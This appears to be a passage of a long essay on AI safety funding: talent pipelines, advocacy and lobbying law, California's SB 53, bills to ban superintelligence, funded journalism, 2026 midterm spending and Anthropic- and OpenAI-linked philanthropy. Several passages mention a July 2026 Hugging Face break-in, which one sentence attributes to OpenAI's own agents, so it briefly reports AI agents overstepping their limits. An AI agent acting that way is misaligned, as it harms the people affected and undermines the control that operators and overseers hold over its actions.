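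John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could train junior ones. Organisations that can't train people hire only those who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from people they trust. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for three months, but they don't remove the shortage of senior researchers, and each new group of fellows adds to the demand for mentors.

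Coefficient Giving, however, says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Both complaints can be true, because many junior researchers want jobs while organisations struggle to find research managers, experienced administrators, policy specialists and founders. Żurek notes that only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety. She also reports that jobs for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, hardly any of whom meet the employer's requirements.

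Kairos argued in April 2026 that a lack of generalists had become the biggest gap, and launched a residency to train some. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. Żurek also suggests that some people who plan to do research would be more useful managing other researchers, which doesn't require being an outstanding researcher.

Employers may also be too strict. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty. This selection may not work well. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which one of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average. Some of the people the field needs have probably already applied and been rejected.

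The evidence for a talent shortage comes largely from organisations that recruit and train people, so it deserves some suspicion. Data on how long jobs stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail would be more convincing. Until someone collects that data, another programme for beginners looks like a worse use of money than one that produces mentors or managers.

### Graduates who work on capabilities

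Some people who train in AI safety go on to make AI systems more capable. In MATS's 2024 survey, one person out of 72 (1.4%) had done so. Its later career records show one alumnus working on capabilities for every eight working on safety. The records are probably more reliable, because people who have left the field have little reason to answer a survey about it.

MATS's defence is that safety has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so each additional one counts for more. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, even a very bad programme that sent 500 people to each side would reduce the ratio from ten to one to seven to one.

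But the ratio may be the wrong thing to measure. In the discussion of Kairos's announcement, one reader asked what would happen if AI companies needed one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to keep up their current speed. If they did, training more safety researchers would let companies go faster, even if every graduate worked on safety, because the well-paid capabilities jobs have plenty of applicants.

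Adding safety staff at AI companies could lead to more powerful systems sooner, and critics of RLHF raise the same worry about research. Extra safety staff reduce the risk if the companies would release their systems at the same pace whether or not those systems were safe. But if customers or regulators would refuse an unreliable product, some of the staff's work will help the companies release more powerful systems sooner.

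A supporter of Kairos replied that it selects people who care about the risk and encourages them to question whether a safety job at an AI company does any good. That seems more useful than a rule against such jobs. Programmes could also report how many alumni work at each company and on what, so that donors can judge the problem, which they can't do from a single figure for everyone "working in AI safety".

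### A narrow culture

Open Philanthropy's survey also shows that much of the field came from the same social circles. Several of the most common influences belong to effective altruism or to the writers around Yudkowsky, and the people in Bergal's stories keep meeting each other at the same workshops. Employers who depend on trusted references will tend to hire from these circles again.

Recruiting through people already in the field has advantages. People who share assumptions can work together quickly, and someone who runs a fellowship needs to know a lot about the field. But newcomers who disagree with the usual view of AI risk may find it harder to get a mentor or a reference, and they are the people most likely to notice a shared mistake. The field could also miss good candidates because they studied at a university without an AI safety group.

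Recent events have widened the pool of applicants. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said they became interested because of the Hugging Face break-in or the AI model Claude Mythos. Some of them will have found the field through the news rather than a reading group. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people, which leaves out most applicants, so whether the newcomers change the culture depends on who gets in.

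### Will AI replace junior researchers?

A student who starts a reading group today may need several years to become a useful researcher. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects AI systems to overtake such students before then. The commenter expects extremely capable AI in 2028 and would already put less money into the earliest stages of recruitment.

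The people Teichman interviewed similarly expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. AI tools already write much of the code, and senior engineers get more out of them because they can tell when the code is bad. Junior engineers often accept bad code and have to rewrite it later.

Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do most of their good outside research, so automating research wouldn't make them useless. The commenter added that clever newcomers will use AI tools to learn faster. Kairos has some evidence for this second point. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. But it attributes the change mainly to urgency, because more people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to start sooner.

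That estimate covers only the top tenth of SPAR's participants and roughly the top third of its student organisers, so it doesn't show that a typical student will be useful in time. But it suggests that donors with short timelines should still fund some early-career programmes. They should prefer those that get capable people into jobs within a year, and be more sceptical of outreach to first-year students. People who encourage students to drop out take on some responsibility for what happens if the jobs don't exist.

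### Founders and mathematicians

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving tried to recruit more experienced people directly. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects to work on problems "that no one owns". The funder is particularly interested in people at leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting something of their own.

Project Tailwind is a sensible response to a shortage of leaders. Someone who has run a team at an AI company needs no introductory course and could supervise several graduates of the fellowships. But if the project recruits a founder from a company's safety team, that company loses a safety researcher. The project does the most good when its founders come from other work or are easy to replace. New organisations also compete with existing ones for scarce managers and administrators.

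Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians aims to recruit people who might never have considered AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute in 12 days. That was enough time to check whether he was serious and had a plausible plan, but not to learn much about whether his colleagues would follow him into the field.

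The institute should do well on the last share in the MATS formula, because few leading mathematicians would have entered AI safety by themselves. The share who stay is much harder to guess, because mathematicians with secure university posts can try a problem in AI safety for a summer and go back to their old work. If $10 million brought in 30 who stayed, each would cost about $333,000, close to the pessimistic estimate for MATS. They might be worth far more than that if they could prove things that existing researchers can't, or train students who can.

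The mathematicians would also have to choose the right problems. A difficult theorem about an idealised AI system may interest mathematicians without helping to make a real one safer. The institute will therefore need people who know both mathematics and AI safety well, and they are among the senior researchers the field is already short of. Before making a larger grant, Coefficient Giving could check how many of the mathematicians are still working on AI safety after two years, and whether safety researchers elsewhere have used any of their results.

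## What does advocacy funding pay for?

A proof or test result makes AI safer only if a company or government acts on it. Donors pay advocates to persuade companies and governments to act, and the cost of this work varies a lot. Policy researchers study what governments could do. The $565,000 that SFF recommended for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2025 would employ about four analysts for a year if each cost $140,000. Lobbyists try to get a particular bill passed or stopped. The cost of lobbying is hard to isolate because the people who meet legislators often write the research too. Campaigners try to change what voters and journalists think about AI. Public campaigns are now a large part of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which SFF recommended $1.61 million.

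Advocacy groups also spend money on elections to try to change who writes the laws, and this costs far more. Public First, a network of political groups that favours stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

One gift can also change what an advocacy group can attempt. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million in its tax filing, more than all the funders in Manifund's table committed in 2025. This was a paper value, because selling so much of a volatile token pushes its price down. Even so, the institute no longer had to raise its budget every year. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training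 the most powerful AI systems, a demand few grantmakers would have funded at the time.

### What the law allows

A single campaign often has several organisations behind it because of American law. A charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after a section of the tax code, can do a limited amount of lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. It can choose to have its lobbying limit set by a formula, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $5 million budget can therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, and one with a $17 million budget reaches the ceiling. A charity can spend at most a quarter of its allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

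The definition of lobbying is narrow, so charities can do more advocacy than one would expect from these numbers. An advertisement that asks readers to tell their senator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying, but a book that argues for a ban on superintelligence usually doesn't. The rule is stricter for private foundations, which pay a tax penalty if they lobby, but they can make general grants to charities that do some lobbying.

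A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit. It can also spend on elections if this isn't its main activity. Among organisations, only political committees can make elections their main activity or donate to federal candidates. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on election advertising, but it can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

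Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to the other two types of organisation. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar donated, a $100 gift to a charity costs the donor $65. The same $65 would fund only $65 of unrestricted lobbying, so the lobbying must do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better use of the money.

Super PACs have to name their donors but 501(c)(4)s generally don't, so a donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a 501(c)(4) that passes the money on to a super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used filings to show that Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) in the Public First network, had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Its only named donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal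 elections, so the $5.5 million came from people who chose not to be named. Anthropic's condition may have had little effect, because a group can use one donor's money for polling and events and spend other donations on elections.

Transformer pointed out that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in American politics, but secrecy can hurt a group that demands openness from AI companies more than it would hurt most groups.

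British charity law sets no percentage limit on campaigning. A charity in England and Wales can campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose, but political campaigning can't become its reason for existing, and it can't support a party or candidate. Groups that want more freedom can operate as ordinary non-profit companies without a charity's tax advantages. Britain also caps outside groups' spending at general elections, and the cap is a small fraction of what Public First spent on one primary in New York.

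### A law that took two attempts

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, grew out of a stronger bill, SB 1047, that State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the year before. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue those that didn't. Its official sponsors (in California, the groups that help draft a bill and organise support for it) included Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and public campaigns. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

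Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report emphasised disclosure more than liability, and Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, following the same approach. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about such risks.

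Donor-funded groups helped get SB 1047 to Newsom's desk. If it had never reached him, he would have had no veto to explain and probably no reason to ask for the report. The groups were also still around the next year to support a second bill. But the law had other help. Wiener was committed to the issue, the governor's advisers supplied much of the final design, and the law required little of the biggest companies because they already published safety policies voluntarily.

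A reasonable guess is that the two campaigns deserve a significant share of the credit, but less than half. If they raised the chance of a law passing from 50% to 70%, for example, they deserve credit for a fifth of its benefits. At a hypothetical combined cost of $5 million, they would be worth funding if the law did more than $25 million worth of good.

The benefits are uncertain too. The law took effect in January 2026 and didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in that July. It may do more to help people respond to incidents than to prevent them. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, has subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in, Mowshowitz reports, although he could also investigate under other laws.

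### Bills to ban superintelligence

Other groups want much more than disclosure. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Days later the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban in Parliament. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) quotes TIME's reporting that ControlAI, a London campaign group, wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one.

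Ji is hostile to ControlAI and first claimed that it had drafted both bills, then published a correction. He still complains that neither sponsor mentioned ControlAI's role in press materials, though Sobel thanked the group in the House of Commons. Campaign groups of every kind draft bills for legislators who lack the staff to do it. Sponsors should still say who wrote the text, since voters have an interest in knowing.

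As part of this lobbying, ControlAI recruited Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, as an adviser. His warnings are harder to dismiss than a campaigner's because he was once responsible for nuclear weapons. In June he published an article calling for Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it everywhere.

MIRI contributed to the American bill less directly. It had done technical research for most of its existence, but by early 2024 its leaders thought this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they prioritised policy and public communication. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers. Mowshowitz says the book persuaded Casar that AI could cause human extinction.

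Soares used to struggle to get legislators' attention. After the events of summer 2026, about six members of Congress joined a meeting he had planned with only one.

If the book did change Casar's mind, MIRI gained a sponsor for a national bill on a budget smaller than the cost of one contested congressional race. However, the bill is far from becoming law. Bills from individual British MPs also rarely pass without government support. A donor could still value such bills for making milder proposals look moderate, but opponents can just as easily use a bill with 20-year sentences to make all AI regulation look extreme.

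### Can donors pay for journalism without shaping it?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for reporting on AI. Its largest programme will give at least $10 million to newsrooms and new media projects by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first two grants are $250,000 for an investigative team at the American broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

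Tarbell also funds individual reporters. Its grants range from $1,000 to $20,000 per project (Otoibhi, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). Its fellowships pay reporters to work in newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian, in some cases for two years.

Most of the money comes from AI safety donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26 million in income since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

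*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published by the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls the journalism funded by Tarbell's grants an "influence operation". The figure in the title is the average grant per article. Tarbell replies that donors have no involvement in the journalism, that independent judges score the applications and that its staff never see a story before publication. The funded articles also disclose the grant.

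The Dossier's best argument, which is compatible with all of this, is that a funder can influence coverage without editing stories, by choosing which ones to pay for. Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. The funding priorities include the leading AI companies, their lobbying and accidents involving AI, but also AI's potential benefits, Chinese AI and the effects on jobs. Even with that range, a grant changes what a newsroom's readers learn about if the reporter would otherwise have covered another subject, such as health care.

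That is influence over which subjects reporters cover. The Dossier offers no evidence of influence over their conclusions, and it admits that nobody has found a memo telling reporters what to write. Two cases suggest that Tarbell tolerates disagreement. It publishes Transformer, which criticised Public First Action for secrecy even though several of that network's donors come from the AI safety community. It also paid for a reporter, Kai Williams, at Understanding AI, a newsletter whose founder, Timothy B. Lee, is sceptical that AI will take over the world. Lee announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that subscribers would now pay Williams's salary.

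Two cases can't rule out a more general bias. Reporters who hope for another grant may avoid annoying the people who award grants, even if nobody at Tarbell wants them to. Tarbell could let outsiders check for bias by comparing the pitches it funds with those it rejects, or fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk.

The programme could also be a poor use of money if AI reporting doesn't need more funding. In a review on Manifund's page, Mowshowitz wrote that he wasn't sure it did, because he never runs short of AI reporting to read. He still thought a small sum could help a new reporter get established, and he was happy to see Tarbell get more funding.

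### Paid organisers and video creators

Irreplaceable, a campaign against AI that launched in August 2026, advertised for organisers to lead student walkouts at more than 100 American colleges. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week. The job also includes running a programme for video creators and other people who post online. The founder of an AI safety fellowship described Irreplaceable as having come out of CAIS, and one of Irreplaceable's strategists also works at CAIS. The campaign's website lists no donors.

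Each organiser was to cover about a dozen campuses, so nine could reach 100 colleges for $18,000 a week. That is very little by the standards of American politics. Critics call it astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Trade unions and churches also pay organisers, and the students who walk out aren't paid, so paying an organiser doesn't make a protest fake. But an organisation that asks students to protest should tell them who funds it.

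The Future of Life Institute openly funds people who make videos and other online material about AI. Such funding can help creators improve their work without changing its message, or it can pay them to say what the funder wants. Viewers can judge which is the case only if creators disclose the payment and the funder publishes its conditions.

The AI industry's allies pay for online attention too. A marketing agency offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, on behalf of Build American AI, the non-profit partner of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. The agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about it, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Four of those videos would cost $20,000, which is more than a week's combined pay for all nine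 student organisers.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked the same network to two X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other posed as an extreme example of such a person. Tyler Johnston isn't a neutral investigator, because he runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' behaviour. If the link is right, the deception is worse than hiding a donor, because it attributes invented statements to the other side.

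### Did donors manufacture the alarm?

David Sacks and other opponents of AI regulation see these groups as parts of one campaign. While Sacks was still at the White House, he shared an article from The Dossier about Humans First, a group that tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, and called it "a censorship power play". The Dossier says that CAIS employees founded Humans First and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Later in 2026, when AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown, Sacks warned of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

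The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes the case in more detail in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It alleges that a network of donors and non-profits exploited the Hugging Face break-in to win support for a slowdown they already wanted. Within seven days of the date the Review gives for the break-in's disclosure, a congressman had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" and 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a government-led slowdown. The non-profits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards gave the letter organisational support. Encode's funders include SFF and the Future of Life Institute.

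Much of this is true. The groups share donors, staff move between them, and some were ready to act when a crisis came. Campaigns against drunk driving and for gun rights work the same way. The Review's evidence for a hidden plan is much weaker. For example, it points to a Guidelight leader who once worked at Longview Philanthropy and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. That history helps explain his views, but it doesn't suggest that 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter they didn't believe. The crisis came from OpenAI's own agents, which the donors didn't control.

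Mowshowitz also objects that if the companies were using fear as marketing or to capture their regulators, they would encourage employees to talk about extinction. Instead, he says, they discourage it, and some of the most worried employees resign so that they can speak. One was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message got more than 100 million views on X in a day, which Obsolete argues no astroturf campaign could achieve. When an industry group portrayed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026, as the candidate of wealthy AI safety donors, he told Semafor that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

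Opinion polls also suggest that events did more than campaigns to make voters care about AI. According to the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. Donors had funded campaigns throughout that year, and no campaign that began that week could explain the jump. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, and much of the public anger was about data centres and jobs, which get little attention from most AI safety donors.

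This makes it hard to believe that donors manufactured the alarm, and it also weakens the groups' claims of success. The groups can more plausibly claim to have influenced what happened next. When legislators suddenly wanted to know what to do, the people ready with answers and draft bills were often people donors had supported for years.

Sacks also has ties to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for less AI regulation and doesn't name its donors. He endorsed the group when it launched, and two of its three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded (Hashim, 2026, *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*). Craft replied that it is neither a donor nor involved, and that employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. These ties don't show that Sacks's charge is wrong, but they do make secret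 money a poor reason to prefer his side.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Announced budgets poorly predicted what AI groups spent on the midterms. The announced figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) and Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*.

| Network | What it wants | Announced | Spent |
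|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | Spending of up to $125 million | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Stricter rules | Fundraising goal of $50 million | More than $63 million |
| Innovation Council Action | Deregulation | More than $100 million | None found |

In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records had found no election spending by Innovation Council Action. The group insisted reports about its spending were still accurate. By November, Hashim had still found no sign of the money. Meta had separately announced $65 million for state elections.

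Public First therefore seems to have outspent its main opponent, contrary to what the announcements suggested. Other totals make the industry look much stronger, but they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leading figures, including Anthropic, whose money went to the side that wants stricter rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Those donors back Leading the Future, but their combined $166 million also includes political giving unrelated to AI.

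Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can matter more. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official filings that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race in New York. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. NDTV Profit later reported that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

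Public First spent $15 million without winning the seat, and nobody knows whether spending $5 million would have produced the same result. The race hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly afterwards that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift. But the employees were objecting to the attack on Bores, and might have done so however much Public First had spent.

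NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates don't help in comparing the two groups, because Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Public First's winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but it's unclear how many of the ten needed its money. The money may have mattered most for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She narrowly won her primary after a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million.

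Even with equal budgets, donors who want stricter federal AI rules would be less likely to succeed than donors who want none. A new federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 out of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, while opponents can block it at any one of these stages.

Backing a winning candidate also doesn't guarantee the policy that funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

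## Can money from AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny of AI?

Anthropic put $20 million into the network that backed stricter AI rules in the midterms. Its founders have pledged thousands of times as much to charity, and some of that money is likely to reach organisations that check the work of AI companies, including Anthropic. The founders and staff could easily pay for all of this checking. But the value of their pledges rises and falls with AI shares, so an investigator who alarms investors makes these funders poorer. The money can pay for independent scrutiny if donors give it before they know what the investigators will find and can't take it back.

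### When FTX failed

AI safety already depends on Coefficient Giving for more than half of its philanthropic money. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving acknowledged the problem with this dependence in an October 2025 post urging other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

The field has lost a similarly important funder before. In 2022 FTX's Future Fund was giving to AI safety at a rate of about $55 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned and said the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised.

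Some grantees also lost money they had already received. Sam Bankman-Fried had misused customers' deposits, so FTX's creditors had a claim on his gifts. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's new managers asked a court for records of $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then ran 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, agreed to repay about $27 million, roughly everything it had received from FTX that year.

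Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding, and SFF offered some of them speculation grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it decided which projects still deserved money. These efforts helped some grantees and left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic's money differs from FTX's because it comes from a company with a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A crash would destroy only what donors hadn't yet given. A charity that sells donated shares immediately is therefore safe, but one that hires staff in expectation of pledged money is taking much the same risk as the Future Fund's grantees did.

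### What have the AI companies and their founders promised?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, for a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion.

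Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). This lets it give money directly to groups of people as well as to charities, but leaves Anthropic in control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, when the company announced the fund in October, shareholders still had to approve the pledge, and Anthropic hadn't disclosed in detail how the fund would be governed or when it would make payments. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't replace the donors behind most AI safety campaigns.

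Anthropic also matches its employees' donations, adding three shares for every share that longer-serving staff give and one for every share from newer staff. About half of its employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that, at about $95 a share, staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company might add $53 billion.

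Much of this money will take time to reach working charities. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put shares into donor-advised funds. These charitable accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, with no deadline.

The founders can give sooner. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth over $280 million a day after the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Their combined sales are about equal to what all philanthropic funders committed to AI safety in 2025. How the Amodeis use the money will be better evidence of their plans than the pledge.

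The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience without saying when it would spend the money. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that in March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the next year. That is about 130 times the $7.6 million that OpenAI's non-profit granted in 2024, but less than half a percent of the foundation's stake, if the stake is worth $220 billion.

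Very little of this money is earmarked for AI safety. Observer reports that the OpenAI non-profit's safety grants in 2024 included $1 million to a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. The foundation was preparing $130 million for AI resilience in 2026, which is 13% of its $1 billion, and only part of the $130 million is for AI safety. Anthropic has announced no safety budget for its new fund. It says its own safety research will stay inside the company, and its example of a cause for the fund is AI's effect on jobs, for which it has already committed $200 million. The employees are a more likely source of safety funding, because TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations.

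### From $370 billion to $40 billion a year

Many forecasts of AI philanthropy come from one calculation by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) added up three sources of money and assumed that donors would spend 10% of it each year. Ransohoff called this "napkin math". The table compares her figures from May with the value of the same pledges at Anthropic's listing price. The newer figures for staff and the fund are TechCrunch's, adjusted from a share price of $95 to $83.

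| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At Anthropic's listing price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion | $220 billion (not updated) |
| Anthropic's founders | $900 billion × 13% × 80% ≈ $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's staff, with matching | about $60 billion | about $66 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | about $70 billion |
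| **Total** | **about $370 billion** | **about $470 billion** |

Spending 10% of $370 billion each year comes to $37 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving was restating this figure, not making a separate estimate, when he spoke to Smith of "$40-ish billion". He also said it depended on donors spending as fast as Ransohoff assumed. Her upper figure of about $100 billion a year requires both companies to double in value and donors to spend 15% annually.

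Ransohoff considers 10% conservative, because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, disagrees. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes him as saying the ultra-wealthy give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year in donations.

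Neither rate fits this money well. Allardice's rate is based on everything rich people own, including what they never intend to give away, whereas Ransohoff counted only money that donors have pledged or a charity already holds. But the OpenAI Foundation holds 60% of the money she counted and plans to give far less than 10%. If it kept giving $1 billion a year and everyone else gave 10%, the total would be $16 billion. That is more believable for the next few years than $40 billion, but it may still be too high, because most staff can't give yet and the founders have set no public schedule for giving.

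Independent scrutiny would need only a small part of the money, even on the lower figures. Coefficient Giving's newest grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI together provide about $58 million a year, and METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. 1% of $16 billion would cover all of this more than twice.

### Can a funder with AI shares pay for criticism?

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, in a round that raised $124 million. In November 2025, Forbes India put his and Cari Tuna's stake at about $500 million. They had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle, which they have not named. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

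The transfer stops the couple from getting richer if Anthropic succeeds, but their philanthropy still has a conflict of interest, because the non-profit can give away more when Anthropic's shares rise. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing, so if the non-profit kept all its shares, they could be worth around $2 billion before accounting for dilution. Moskovitz's giving doesn't depend on that money. Forbes India puts his personal fortune and the couple's foundation at about $21 billion combined. Much of that wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI.

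Other AI safety donors invested alongside Moskovitz in the 2021 round. Anthropic's announcement named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant, so the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences all invested in Anthropic in the same round. Unless these donors have sold their shares, a grantee that switches from one of these funders to another is still funded by someone with a stake in Anthropic.

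The ties are also personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Berger replied that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to the company it might need to criticise. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme.

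Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and says those bodies should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares would meet a narrow reading of the rule even if most of its budget came from donations by Anthropic's employees.

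If a reviewer's report cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, the three Anthropic pledges in the table would lose about $12 billion, more than six times what philanthropic funders will commit to AI safety this year. The reviewer could notice this without any donor making a threat. Most donors would also sincerely think that the lost money could have done a lot of good.

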